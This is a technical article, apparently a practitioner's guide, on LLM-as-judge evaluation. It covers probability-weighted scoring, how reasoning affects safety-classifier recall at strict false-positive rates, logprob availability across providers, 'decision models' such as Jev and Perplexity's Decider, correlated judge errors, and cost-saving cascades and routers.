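| Judge | Likeliest score, with explanation | Mean, with explanation | Likeliest score, no explanation | Mean, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
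| Mistral 7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |

Most of the mean's advantage comes from breaking ties. Without explanations, GPT-4o's most likely score was the same for both responses in 17% of pairs, and the mean picked the better response in 72% of those. A tie counts as half correct, so breaking these ties adds 0.17 × (72 − 50), or 3.7 points, which is almost the whole difference of 4.0. For Llama, the same calculation gives 6.7 of 7.1 points. The mean is therefore most useful for ranking answers of similar quality. It helps much less when a team only wants to know whether an answer scores at least 4.

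Asking for a score from 1 to 99 does not have the same effect. GPT-4o's most likely scores still tied in 20% of pairs, and its accuracy fell by 2.3 points. When GPT-4o ranked a whole list of responses in one call, the mean was not clearly more accurate, although its probabilities were closer to the human preferences.

Probabilities can also settle some comparisons in which the judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second. Counting one verdict for each order produces a tie, but A's average probability is 65%, which favours A. When Wang and colleagues let Llama 3.1 8B declare ties, averaging the probabilities before choosing a winner raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%.

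The judges in this study are old, but newer small models show the same pattern. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested open models including Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B on 30 combinations of model and dataset. The mean score agreed with human rankings better than the most likely score did in most of the runs where the two could be compared. The paper also tested five scales, from 1–3 to 1–100, and each was the best in at least one combination, so scales are worth testing on a team's own labelled outputs.

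### What a written explanation does to the probabilities

In the RewardBench results above, the mean beat the most likely score by an average of 7.4 points without explanations and 2.3 points with them. Explanations narrowed the score distributions, reducing the average standard deviation from about 10% of the scale to 4% for GPT-4o and from 10% to 6% for Llama. When nearly all the probability is on one score, the mean and the most likely score are almost the same.

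Removing the explanation raised the accuracy of the mean by 6.5 points on average, but the accuracy of the most likely score by only 1.4. Across both scoring formats, the mean was more accurate without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases. A designer who reads only the written score would therefore miss most of the benefit of removing the explanation and see little reason to do so.

Explanations still helped the small models when they had to name the better of two responses. With the mean, explanations raised accuracy on RewardBench from 68.6% to 74.2% for Llama, from 59.1% to 63.9% for Mistral, and from 48.8% to 69.7% for Prometheus. Wang and colleagues suggest that small models find it hard to compare two texts directly, so the benefit of reasoning outweighs the information lost from the probabilities. Having the model score both responses in one prompt, without an explanation, recovered much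 of the difference on RewardBench. GPT-4o did better without an explanation on RewardBench (90.5% against 88.6%) but slightly worse on MT-Bench (85.9% against 87.3%).

These explanations were short, the models had no training in lengthy reasoning, and the researchers tried only one explanation prompt for each format. So the results don't show that a modern reasoning model would judge better with its reasoning off.

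### What the mean cannot correct

A finer score does not help if the judge applies the wrong standard. Haldar and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B grade news summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, then compared the mean scores, rounded to whole numbers, with the median of three expert ratings. On fluency, agreement was worse than chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen. The unrounded means still correlated positively in rank with the expert ratings, at 0.25 and 0.30, so the judges partly matched the experts' ordering but placed the summaries on the wrong part of the scale. The rubric may have contributed, since it required text free of formatting problems and all the summaries were in lower case.

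Rounding also removed most of the benefit of using probabilities. On the other three criteria, the rounded mean and the most likely score differed by at most 0.005 in their agreement with the experts.

The researchers then used 1,280 expert-rated summaries to train a simple model that converts the five probabilities into an expert rating. On 320 other summaries, this raised the fluency alpha to 0.38 for Gemma and 0.39 for Qwen. A similar model trained on the judge's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the prompt, reached 0.56 and 0.60. Across the two judges and four criteria, the activation-based model did better than the best probability-based score in seven of eight cases, although the two margins on relevance were within the noise.

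So even the full set of score probabilities leaves out some of the information about a text in the judge's activations. Using that information requires an open-weight model and many human labels. The result may also overstate the advantage of using activations, because summaries of the same articles, written by the same 16 systems, appeared in both the training and the test data.

### When false alarms have to be rare

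A probability also lets the designer choose how high a score must be before the judge flags a request. Suppose a safety judge screens 100,000 requests, of which 1,000 are unsafe. If it wrongly flags 15% of the 99,000 safe requests, it raises 14,850 false alarms. A false-positive rate of 1% reduces this to 990. To reach that rate, the designer runs the judge on requests known to be safe and sets the threshold so that only 1% of them score above it. The judge's recall is then the share of unsafe requests that score above the threshold.

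*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025), a study from Apple, measured recall this way for judges with and without reasoning. The two tasks were detecting unsafe prompts and replies, and detecting hallucinations, meaning answers that the source text provided with the question did not support. The judges included ordinary Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, reasoning models such as QwQ-32B, and models fine-tuned for one of the tasks, such as Lynx for hallucinations. In both modes, the researchers supplied the beginning of the answer format and read the probabilities of the two permitted labels. In the reasoning mode, they did this after the model had finished reasoning.

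| Judge and task | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, reasoning | Recall at 1% false positives, direct | Recall at 1%, reasoning | Recall at 5%, direct | Recall at 5%, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, safety | 76.9% | 80.6% | 40.0% | 13.8% | 62.6% | 46.0% |
| QwQ-32B, safety | 80.4% | 80.6% | 31.7% | 8.1% | 59.1% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, safety | 79.4% | 81.9% | 32.6% | 30.4% | 62.3% | 59.7% |
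| Lynx 8B, hallucination | 71.9% | 83.0% | 46.5% | 35.4% | 59.0% | 60.5% |
| QwQ-32B, hallucination | 81.4% | 85.8% | 51.8% | 39.2% | 65.6% | 69.1% |

Reasoning raised accuracy but lowered recall at the strict threshold in all five rows. The fine-tuned safety judge caught 40.0% of unsafe cases when it answered directly and 13.8% when it reasoned first, one of the largest losses in the study. Qwen2.5 14B lost only about two points on the same task.

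When the threshold was loosened to allow 5% false positives, the reasoning judges did better than the direct ones on hallucinations but not on safety. Detecting hallucinations requires the judge to work through a source to check an answer, and there reasoning improved the ranking of cases overall, though not at the very top. On safety, the fine-tuned judge ranked cases better without reasoning over the full range of thresholds. The chance that a random unsafe case scored higher than a random safe one was 0.884 without reasoning and 0.855 with it. Some of reasoning's apparent gain in accuracy on safety may therefore come from where the standard threshold of 0.5 fell, and a better-placed threshold might have given the direct judge much of the same gain.

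*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) found a similar gap. At a 1% false positive rate, a small classifier that writes no text caught 44.8% of harmful cases, while a reasoning judge caught 10.1%. This is weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning, because the two models also have different architectures. When Na trained the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model with and without reasoning, the average F1 scores were nearly equal (81.35 and 81.42), but that comparison did not include strict thresholds.

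### Why reasoning makes errors look certain

To see how confidence develops, Chegini and colleagues stopped a judge after each token of its reasoning and read the probability of "unsafe". For one harmless request, the probability rose from 9% to 99%. Averaged over all false alarms, the probability climbed steadily to near certainty.

Some of that climb follows from how the researchers chose the cases. A false alarm must end above 50%, so the average for false alarms is likely to rise. But the selection doesn't require false alarms to end near 100%, and the judge's wrong verdicts were much less confident without reasoning.

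When a judge reasons before giving its label, the label's probability measures how likely that word is to follow the reasoning, not how likely the judgment is to be right. After a paragraph arguing that a request is unsafe, the word "unsafe" is close to certain, however good or bad the argument. *Cherry-pick Override* reached the same conclusion about a judge that had to fill in a reasoning field before its verdict, finding that the verdict token only repeats a decision already made in the text. The uncertainty is in which argument the judge happens to write, and a single reply cannot show that.

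A judge can be more accurate than another and still do worse at a strict threshold, as in a hypothetical example with 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe requests.

| | Direct | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Safe requests flagged at a threshold of 0.5 | 100 | 50 |
| Unsafe requests caught at a threshold of 0.5 | 750 | 800 |
| Accuracy | 82.5% | 87.5% |
| Unsafe requests caught with only 10 false alarms | 400 | 160 |

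The direct judge scores most of its 100 false alarms between 0.5 and 0.8. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes 90 of them and keeps the 400 unsafe requests that score higher. The reasoning judge scores all 50 of its false alarms and all 800 of the unsafe requests it catches above 0.99. If false alarms and correct detections are randomly ordered within that range, raising the threshold enough to remove four-fifths of the false alarms also removes four-fifths of the correct detections.

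Reasoning can still help at a strict threshold if it prevents enough errors. On CovidQA, a set of questions about Covid-19 research, QwQ-32B wrongly flagged only 2.4% of supported answers after reasoning. Its recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without.

A designer who needs a strict threshold also needs many labelled examples of safe requests. A threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate depends on the ten highest-scoring safe requests if there are 1,000 of them, and on only one if there are 100. Even with 1,000, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

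### Asking the judge how sure it is

If token probabilities are not available, the prompt can ask the judge to state its confidence as a number. Chegini and colleagues had QwQ-32B give a label and a confidence from 0 to 100 on the safety tests, then compared the stated confidence with the token probability from the same prompt.

| Recall at 1% false positives | Direct | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
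| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Token probabilities and stated confidence ranked cases in a similar order, with a correlation above 0.8. But stated confidence takes only a few distinct values. If a judge outputs "95" for hundreds of requests, any threshold flags all of them or none. On three of the nine test sets, recall with stated confidence was zero in both modes.

For a judge that reasons, though, stated confidence did almost as well on average as token probability, because reasoning had already removed much of the probability's resolution. A team that can't turn reasoning off therefore loses little on average by asking for stated confidence, but the results varied widely between test sets. Recall was 29.0% with stated confidence and 6.7% with token probability on one test set, but 0% and 31.5% on another.

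Another option is to require more certainty in the prompt. When QwQ-32B reasoned, telling it to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised its recall on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, from 21.5% to 40.1%. This narrowed but did not close the gap with the direct judge.

### Combining a direct and a reasoned verdict

In *Reasoning's Razor*, the best remedy was to run the judge with and without reasoning and average the two probabilities. If a harmless request gets a 0.99 probability of being unsafe with reasoning and 0.30 without it, the average is 0.65, well below that of a request rated unsafe in both modes. On CovidQA, averaging reached a recall of 79.2% at a 1% false positive rate, higher than either mode alone.

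Chegini and colleagues conclude that the combination consistently matches or beats the better mode, but in their safety results, its average recall at the strict threshold was higher than the direct judge's for three of five ordinary models and lower for the other two. The largest loss was from 36.1% to 33.0%, for Qwen2.5 32B. For a safety filter with a strict limit on false alarms, the direct verdict alone is often about as good and much cheaper.

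The combination requires one reasoning call and one direct call. In the earlier example of a 1,000-token prompt, it would cost 18% more than reasoning alone, but 6.7 times as much as a direct verdict. The two calls can run at the same time, so the combination takes no longer than the reasoning call alone. Someone who already pays for reasoning can add the direct verdict cheaply, provided the model has a mode without reasoning and returns probabilities in both modes.

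### Which providers return the probabilities

Many providers' interfaces do not return token probabilities, which developers usually request as logarithms called "logprobs". Anthropic offers an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software, but the Chinese edition of its guide, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the logprobs field of the reply as always empty. On Google's developer forum, Jiri_Podivin reported in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* that Gemini's equivalent interface rejected requests for logprobs, and a reply confirmed that it did not yet support them. The reply did not cover Google's native interface.

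OpenAI's reasoning models have generally not returned token probabilities since o1-preview, according to a reply in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*. Some later models do if the developer sets reasoning effort to "none". A developer in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reported getting the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-5.4 this way but still having trouble with GPT-5.4 mini. Another, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, got an empty list when the request also required a fixed data format for the reply, the usual way to make sure software can read a verdict. OpenAI has since replaced these models, so a designer should send a test request to the exact model and settings the judge will use.

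Even where the probabilities are available, a limit of 20 tokens can distort the score. Twenty tokens are usually enough for "yes" and "no" or a five-point scale, but on a scale of 1 to 100 most of the permitted scores will be missing, and the mean will cover only the scores returned.

A team that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware avoids these limits because it can read the probability of every token. A team using a closed model can send the same request several times and average the scores. Averaging also works for a judge that reasons, since each run may produce a different argument, but the team pays for every run.

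## Classifiers that answer a whole rubric in one request

A decision model returns the probability of each allowed answer and writes no text. It can grade an output on every criterion in one request, for a small fraction of what an LLM judge costs. In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison, two decision models were often about as accurate as low-priced LLM judges, but the two kinds of judge made many of the same mistakes.

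### What a decision model receives and returns

TypeSafe AI introduced this kind of model with Jev, released on September 14, 2026. A request to Jev contains a record and a list of questions about it. To grade an output, the designer puts the user's prompt and the output in the record and turns each criterion into a question. *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) describes three types of question. The table shows how each might apply to the answer about Chris Tucker's first film. The replies are invented.

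| Question | Type | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| The answer names the right film. | Yes or no (TypeSafe's name is "Noul", short for Bernoulli) | 0.22 |
| How naturally does it read? (1 stilted, 2 acceptable, 3 fluent) | Score | 0.05, 0.25, 0.70; score 2.65 |
| What is its main fault? | Choice | wrong fact 0.81, off topic 0.06, harmful 0.01, none 0.12 |

The score of 2.65 is the probability-weighted mean. Jev also returns a confidence figure with Score and Choice answers.

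An LLM judge that gives a one-word verdict on every question in one call returns similar information, but its earlier verdicts can influence later ones, its output costs money, and the probabilities are often unavailable. Jev's output is free and, according to TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, Jev evaluates the questions in parallel and in isolation from one another. If so, the answers are as independent as those from separate calls, with the designer paying for the judged text to be read only once. Rao and Callison-Burch did not test whether questions in the same request affect one another's answers.

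Jev can give a wrong answer a high probability. TypeSafe's founder writes in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) that Jev can't hallucinate, but this is true only in the sense that it can't return an answer that isn't on the list.

TypeSafe AI recommends asking narrow questions that a knowledgeable person could settle in a few seconds, and combining the answers with ordinary code. Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) reports that Jev's documentation rules out using it for counting, comparing dates and arithmetic. A criterion such as "the reply is under 200 words" therefore belongs in a program, and "the calculation is right" needs a judge that can work through the steps. A decision model also gives no reasons, so a team has only the probabilities to help explain a wrong verdict.

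Perplexity's Decider accepts requests in the same form. Perplexity fine-tuned it from Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, so a decision model can be an ordinary LLM with different training and a different form of output. Perplexity has published Decider's weights, but TypeSafe has published neither Jev's weights nor its training data.

Larger companies soon followed. OpenAI's version takes the same three types of question and also accepts images (Willison, 2026, *Release*). Microsoft has a model for classification, verification and similar tasks (Smith, 2026, *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*). Google advertises 1,000 questions in one pass (Choi and Yu, 2026, *Gemini Decisions API*). Rao and Callison-Burch tested only Jev and the Decider.

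### Price and speed

Jev gave 5,003 verdicts for 6.3 cents in 29 seconds. The three LLM judges cost more and took longer on the same outputs and criteria, as the table shows.

| LLM judge | Cost ÷ Jev's, separate calls | Cost ÷ Jev's, joint calls | Time ÷ Jev's, separate calls | Time ÷ Jev's, joint calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 16 | 30 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 325 | 182 | 33 | 45 |
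| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 66 | 54 | 220 | 350 |

The LLM judges cost 18 to 357 times as much as the Decider and took 5 to 67 times as long. Perplexity's limit of ten requests a second accounted for most of the Decider's running time. DeepSeek's times depend heavily on the companies hosting it, so the ratio of 350 reflects that service more than LLM judges in general.

The Decider charges $0.02 per million input tokens and Jev $0.042, yet the Decider's total bill was only about 9% lower. This implies that Perplexity counted nearly twice as many tokens for the same records and questions. Bills from a trial batch are therefore a better basis for choosing than list prices.

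All three LLM judges reasoned and wrote an explanation with each verdict, so the ratios overstate the saving over an LLM judge that generates less text. The next table uses the earlier example of a ten-criterion rubric, in which a joint request contains 3,600 tokens. The LLM is GPT-6 Luna, one of the cheapest current models, and the table assumes that a request has the same number of tokens for every model.

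| Judge | Cost of grading 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|
| Decider | $0.07 |
| Jev | $0.15 |
| OpenAI's decision model | $0.36 |
| GPT-6 Luna, joint call, verdicts only | $0.46 |
| GPT-6 Luna, joint call with reasoning | $1.21 |
| GPT-6 Luna, separate calls with reasoning | $4.66 |

The terse joint call costs three times as much as Jev. OpenAI's decision model is only 22% cheaper than the joint call, because OpenAI charges the same input price for both and the terse call produces little output. For a team that grades a few thousand outputs a month, the difference is a dollar or two, and a judge's accuracy matters far more.

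The difference in speed may also be smaller against a terse judge. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) shows one recorded example with four questions about a customer's complaint. Gemini 3.8 Flash, told to answer briefly, took 1.38 seconds and Jev took 0.45. That ratio of about three is far below the 33 to 45 that Rao and Callison-Burch measured for Gemini with reasoning and explanations, though one example can't establish a typical ratio. The accuracy of a terse judge on these outputs is unknown.

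### Accuracy on nine panels

The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the human label exactly. The decision models answered Choice questions, and the LLM judges used separate calls. The last column shows how often a single human rater matched the rounded average of the others, where this could be calculated.

| What the judge graded | Jev | Decider | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek | One human |
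|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers | 81.0% | 80.3% | 77.8% | 76.1% | 79.2% | – |
| Chatbot replies on health | 77.1% | 75.4% | 70.4% | 79.6% | 76.4% | – |
| Learners' essays | 13.4% | 47.1% | 14.1% | 29.8% | 15.0% | 51.4% |
| Single dialogue turns | 56.2% | 50.1% | 57.7% | 60.6% | 59.5% | 63.8% |
| Whole dialogues | 48.6% | 41.1% | 46.7% | 56.9% | 46.9% | 64.9% |
| Assistant replies | 48.6% | 63.1% | 39.2% | 54.6% | 46.8% | – |
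| Long answers to Reddit questions | 68.7% | 69.5% | 71.6% | 67.4% | 65.0% | 55.4% |
| Dialogue replies (Topical-Chat) | 62.0% | 60.6% | 62.5% | 65.6% | 58.8% | 61.7% |
| Dialogue replies (PersonaChat) | 56.4% | 57.8% | 60.6% | 60.6% | 57.8% | 72.6% |

With three LLM judges and nine panels, each decision model has 27 comparisons. Rao and Callison-Burch sorted them by whether the difference was statistically significant and, if not, whether the data ruled out a gap of more than five points.

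| | Significantly better | Significantly worse | Within five points | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev against separate calls | 4 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Jev against joint calls | 4 | 3 | 9 | 11 |
| Decider against separate calls | 8 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Decider against joint calls | 8 | 6 | 5 | 8 |

Two judges may differ in accuracy even when a comparison between them is inconclusive. On 60 PersonaChat replies, Gemini was 4.3 points more accurate than Jev, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to +9.0. That sample is too small to rule out either a nine-point advantage for Gemini or no difference.

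Jev did significantly worse than separate calls in four comparisons, three of them against Gemini, by far the most expensive of the three LLM judges. Gemini was also the most accurate LLM judge, or tied for first, on six of the seven panels with ordered scales. Replacing an LLM judge with Jev therefore makes more sense for a team that uses Luna or DeepSeek than for one that uses Gemini.

The Decider's eight wins against separate calls are weaker evidence than the count suggests, because three are on the assistant replies from HelpSteer2, and Perplexity's training data included human labels from that benchmark. Three more wins are on the essays and two are on the chemistry answers. All five of its losses are on the two panels of dialogue turns and whole dialogues.

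### Where exact accuracy misleads

On the assistant replies, a rule that gives a fixed answer without reading anything scores 60.0%, which beats Jev and all three LLM judges. On the long answers, a rule that looks only at whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer scores 68.1%, and no judge's score differs significantly from that. Similar accuracy on these panels is weak evidence that one judge can replace another, because a judge could reach that accuracy without assessing the criteria.

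On the essays, the raters put 36.3% of the verdicts in the top two of five levels, while Jev and the LLM judges put at most 4.2% there. Jev and Luna count as equivalent on this panel because they are within five points of each other, but both were wrong about 86% of the time.

Jev still ranked the essays well. Its total scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the raters' overall scores, compared with 0.74 for the Decider, 0.72 for Gemini and 0.66 for Luna. A team choosing the better of two essays would find little difference between Jev and the Decider, despite the gap between Jev's exact accuracy of 13.4% and the Decider's 47.1%. Much of Jev's error comes from grading about one level too strictly.

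How half levels are rounded also affects the result. Two raters scored each essay, and the average of their scores fell halfway between two levels for 46.8% of essays. Rao and Callison-Burch rounded these averages up, which makes a harsh judge look worse. The Decider scored essays 0.46 levels too low on average when compared with labels rounded up, but its average error was almost zero when the labels were rounded down.

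### How the question is worded

On the two panels with yes-or-no criteria, Rao and Callison-Burch sent each criterion to the decision models both alone and with a fixed instruction. In the instruction, they asked whether the submission satisfied the criterion and defined "yes" to mean that the thing described was present.

| Accuracy on yes-or-no questions | Criterion alone | With the instruction |
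|---|---|---|
| Jev, chemistry answers | 69.4% | 80.1% |
| Jev, chatbot replies on health | 76.4% | 77.3% |
| Decider, chemistry answers | 76.6% | 80.0% |
| Decider, chatbot replies on health | 79.6% | 71.9% |

Jev was more accurate than every LLM judge on the chemistry answers, but without the instruction it would have been less accurate than all of them. The largest gain came on the criterion "Explaining sentence 2: any additional energy becomes kinetic energy", which states a fact but not the question to answer about it. The definitions supplied that question.

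The same instruction hurt Jev most on a criterion requiring replies to contain no harmful inaccuracies. Here "yes" means that something is absent, which conflicts with the definition. The loss is based on at most 13 verdicts, but it suggests phrasing every criterion as a full question and separately checking those that ask about an absence.

Accuracy also depends on the type of question. Jev's Score answers, rounded to the nearest level, were significantly more accurate than its Choice answers on four of the seven panels with ordered scales, and not significantly worse on any. On single dialogue turns, Score answers were 66.7% accurate and Choice answers 56.2%. This may be partly for the same reason that the mean works better in token-probability scores, but the Score questions also left out the option to abstain, which could have contributed to the difference. The Decider was significantly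 more accurate with Score questions on two panels and less accurate on two others, so the best question type may differ between decision models.

### Whether the probabilities can be trusted

Almeida claims that Jev's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. On the two yes-or-no panels, the average gap between Jev's probabilities and the actual frequencies was 6 to 10 percentage points. On the chemistry answers, Jev was wrong 46% of the time when its probability was between 0.4 and 0.6, and less than 10% of the time when it was above 0.9 or below 0.1. The Decider's gap reached 15 points on the health replies, where it was overconfident in both directions. Rao and Callison-Burch did not measure calibration on the ordered scales.

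Jev's verdicts were also fairly stable. Over five runs on the chemistry answers, about 3% of verdicts changed at least once, always where the average probability was close to one half. The Decider gave identical answers when the researchers repeated requests a few minutes later. Luna changed 11 of 82 verdicts in a repeat test, but that test used the harder panels with ordered scales, where nobody reran Jev.

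### The same mistakes from different designs

LLM judges reason before answering and decision models write nothing, so the two might fail on different outputs. To test this, Rao and Callison-Burch took each decision model's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven panels with ordered scales and counted how often the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer.

The judges would repeat some of each other's errors by chance, especially if they are all harsh. Suppose the raters gave an essay's vocabulary a 4 and Jev gave it a 3. If Luna gives a 3 to 60% of the other essays whose vocabulary the raters scored 4, it has a 60% chance of repeating Jev's error even if the two judges' mistakes are otherwise unrelated. The researchers calculated this baseline for every verdict and averaged the results.

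| | LLM verdicts that repeated the error | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Jev's 84 most confident errors | 96.0% (242 of 252) | 50.3% |
| The Decider's 84 most confident errors | 86.5% (218 of 252) | 47.9% |

More expensive LLM judging hardly changed the share of Jev's confident errors that the LLM judges repeated. They repeated 96.8% in joint calls, 97.2% at high reasoning effort, and 94.8% with the higher-priced model from each company. For the Decider, the higher-priced models did somewhat better, repeating 79.8% of its confident errors.

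The essays were the exception for the Decider, although the LLM judges were also wrong on all 36 verdicts there. Like the Decider, they scored below the human label every time, and in 20 of the 36 they were even further below it. Counting only identical wrong answers therefore misses some of the error that the Decider and the LLM judges share.

These figures cover only the most confident errors. Across all of Jev's errors, the LLM judges repeated the wrong answer 19 to 34 percentage points more often than the baseline on six panels and 9 points more often on the essays. This correlation still matters when a team checks one judge against another. On the assistant replies, Jev and the LLM judges agreed with one another at a weighted kappa of 0.66 but with the human labels at only 0.31. A team that validated Jev by comparing it with Gemini would greatly overestimate its accuracy.

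Correlated errors also limit the benefit of combining judges. The median verdict of a decision model and the three LLM judges was never significantly more accurate than the best of them alone. The correlation is mildly reassuring for a team that only wants a cheaper judge, since many of the decision model's mistakes will be ones the team's LLM judge already made.

### Why the judges might fail together

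Some of the "errors" may come from doubtful labels. On the panels with several raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors are on cases where the raters disagreed. If four judges confidently give the same answer and the humans are split, the label may be no better than the judges' answer. But doubtful labels can't explain the other ten errors, where the raters were unanimous.

The raters may have followed conventions that the criterion texts left out. For instance, people who mark learners' essays may overlook small slips that a judge penalises. The judges also read a version of the essay rubric that described the top level of each criterion as "native-like facility", which could have discouraged high marks. The original rubric used that phrase only for the overall score. These explanations do not easily fit the Decider, which read the same texts and whose Score answers matched the labels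 51.0% of the time, almost as often as an individual human did. Rao and Callison-Burch could not explain that result.

The judges may also have acquired the same scoring tendencies in training, including rarely giving top marks. The Decider could have acquired them directly, because Perplexity's training code used GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model in the same family as Luna, to label synthetic examples for it. The number of examples Sol labelled is not public, and neither is the training data for Jev or the LLM judges.

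Another possibility is that every judge reads criteria too literally. TypeSafe warns that Jev may do this with negation and the scope of a question. But the LLM judges had instructions to pay attention to both and still repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors.

The experiment can't separate these causes, and several may operate at once. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest giving the same texts to untrained human readers. If those readers also marked too harshly, the likely cause would be missing conventions, and a designer could fix part of the problem by adding graded examples to the rubric. If they marked like the original raters, the more likely cause would be habits the models share. The experiment also tested only two decision models, too few to show that the whole class shares LLM judges' errors.

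### Fine-tuning a small judge on human labels

A team with enough human labels can train a judge on its own raters' standard instead of describing that standard in a rubric. Rao and Callison-Burch report that *TransGAT* (2025), an essay scorer trained this way, reached a weighted kappa of 0.854 on the same collection of learners' essays. On their sample, the Decider reached 0.42, Gemini 0.29 and Jev 0.15. Individual human raters reached only 0.50 on that sample, so the two studies probably measured agreement differently, and the trained scorer's true advantage is uncertain.

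The Decider was the only judge to beat the fixed answer on the assistant replies with its Choice questions, and this may also reflect training on the right labels. But its training data may have included the replies used in the test, in which case the result partly reflects memorization. A team that fine-tunes a judge needs to keep some labelled outputs, and any other outputs for the same prompts, out of the training set.

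The source of the labels matters as much as their number. A small judge trained on a larger model's verdicts, like those of Liu, Yu and colleagues, is cheap to run but likely to copy the larger model's mistakes. Human labels cost more, but without them a judge can't learn where LLM judges go wrong.

Smaller adjustments need fewer labels, but may not help. When the researchers used a separate set of chemistry answers to choose a new threshold for Jev's yes-or-no answers, accuracy on the test panel fell from 80.1% to 78.9%. A correction seems more promising for the essays, where Jev ranked them well but scored them too low. Haldar and colleagues corrected a similar error in token-probability scores by training a simple model on expert ratings, but nobody has tried this with Jev's probabilities on these essays.

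Choosing a smaller hosted decision model now saves little money. EconoTimes' *Perplexity Sets Input Fees for Two Decision Models at $0.01 and $0.02* (2026) reports that Perplexity offers a 4-billion-parameter version at half the price of the 27-billion one. In the ten-criterion example, the smaller model saves less than four cents per 1,000 outputs, which for most teams wouldn't be worth even a small loss of accuracy.

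## Sending uncertain cases to a costlier judge

In a cascade, a cheap judge grades every case, and those with uncertain grades go to a costlier judge, called the fallback. This can cut the cost of grading by more than half with little loss of accuracy. A cascade is rarely much more accurate than the best single judge, because the two judges tend to be wrong on the same cases.

### What a cascade costs and how accurate it is

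If the cheap judge costs c₁ per case, the fallback costs c₂, and the cheap judge passes on a share d of the cases, the expected cost per case is

c₁ + d·c₂.

If the cheap judge costs c₁ per case, the fallback costs c₂, and the cheap judge passes on a fraction d of cases, the average cost per case is c₁ + d·c₂. With c₁ = 0.1, c₂ = 1 and d = 0.3, the average is 0.4, which is 60% less than sending every case to the fallback. Because the cheap judge runs on every case, using both judges saves money only if c₁ is less than (1 − d)·c₂. For example, a cheap judge at half the fallback's price saves nothing if it passes on half the cases. Cases that are passed on also take longer, because the two judges run one after the other.

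The cascade returns the fallback's verdict on every case it passes on, so its accuracy can differ from the fallback's only on the cases it keeps. Suppose it keeps 700 of 1,000 cases, and that among those, only the cheap judge is right on 14 and only the fallback is right on 20. The cascade then gets 6 fewer of the 1,000 cases right than the fallback would, so its accuracy is 0.6 percentage points lower.

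How much better the fallback is on the other 300 cases does not affect this gap. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example from 352 verdicts on assistant replies, with the decision model Jev as the cheap judge and Gemini 3.8 Flash as the fallback. At one threshold, Jev sent 51 of the verdicts to Gemini. Only Gemini was right on 16 of those, and only Jev was right on one. Of the 301 that Jev kept, only Jev was right on 27 and only Gemini was right on 32. The cascade's accuracy was 52.8%, well above Jev's 48.6% but below Gemini's 54.3%.

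The same arithmetic lets a team check the cascade without human labels. The team runs both judges on a sample and counts the kept cases on which they disagree. Whatever the right verdicts are, the cascade's accuracy can differ from the fallback's by at most those cases' share of the sample. In the example of 1,000 pass-or-fail cases, the judges disagree on 34 kept cases, so the gap is at most 3.4 points.

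### Choosing a judge before any verdict

A cascade uses the cheap judge's verdict and confidence to decide whether to call the costlier judge, while a router chooses between them from the case itself, so only one judge runs per case. If the router sends a share d of cases to the costlier judge, the cost is (1 − d)·c₁ + d·c₂, plus the cost of running the router. With the numbers above, that is 0.37, compared with 0.40 for the cascade. The saving is small when the cheap judge is very cheap. Routing is also harder, because the router must predict from the text alone where the cheap judge will go wrong.

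Both designs began as ways to answer questions cheaply. Zhang and colleagues describe *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) as querying language models one after another until one gives a satisfactory answer.

The simplest way to route verdicts on a rubric is to send every verdict on a difficult criterion to the better judge. On long answers to Reddit questions, Jev was wrong on 59% of its factuality verdicts and on fewer than 20% for each of the other two criteria. When Rao and Callison-Burch sent every factuality verdict to GPT-5.6 Luna and kept Jev's verdicts on the other two, accuracy was 69.8%, below the 71.5% Luna reached by judging every criterion itself. A cascade that sent Luna only the verdicts on which Jev had low confidence reached 72.1%, but the confidence threshold was chosen on the same answers used to measure accuracy.

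### Training a router to stay within a budget

Zhang and colleagues trained a router called RACER (Robust Adaptive Cost-Efficient Routing) to decide when a judge should reason before comparing two responses. Reasoning had helped their judges mainly on mathematics and code, so a router that identified such cases could get most of the benefit for part of the cost.

1. **Record both verdicts.** A Qwen3 judge compares about 40,000 pairs of responses with known preferences, once with reasoning and once without. Each verdict earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its cost is the number of tokens used, relative to a direct verdict.
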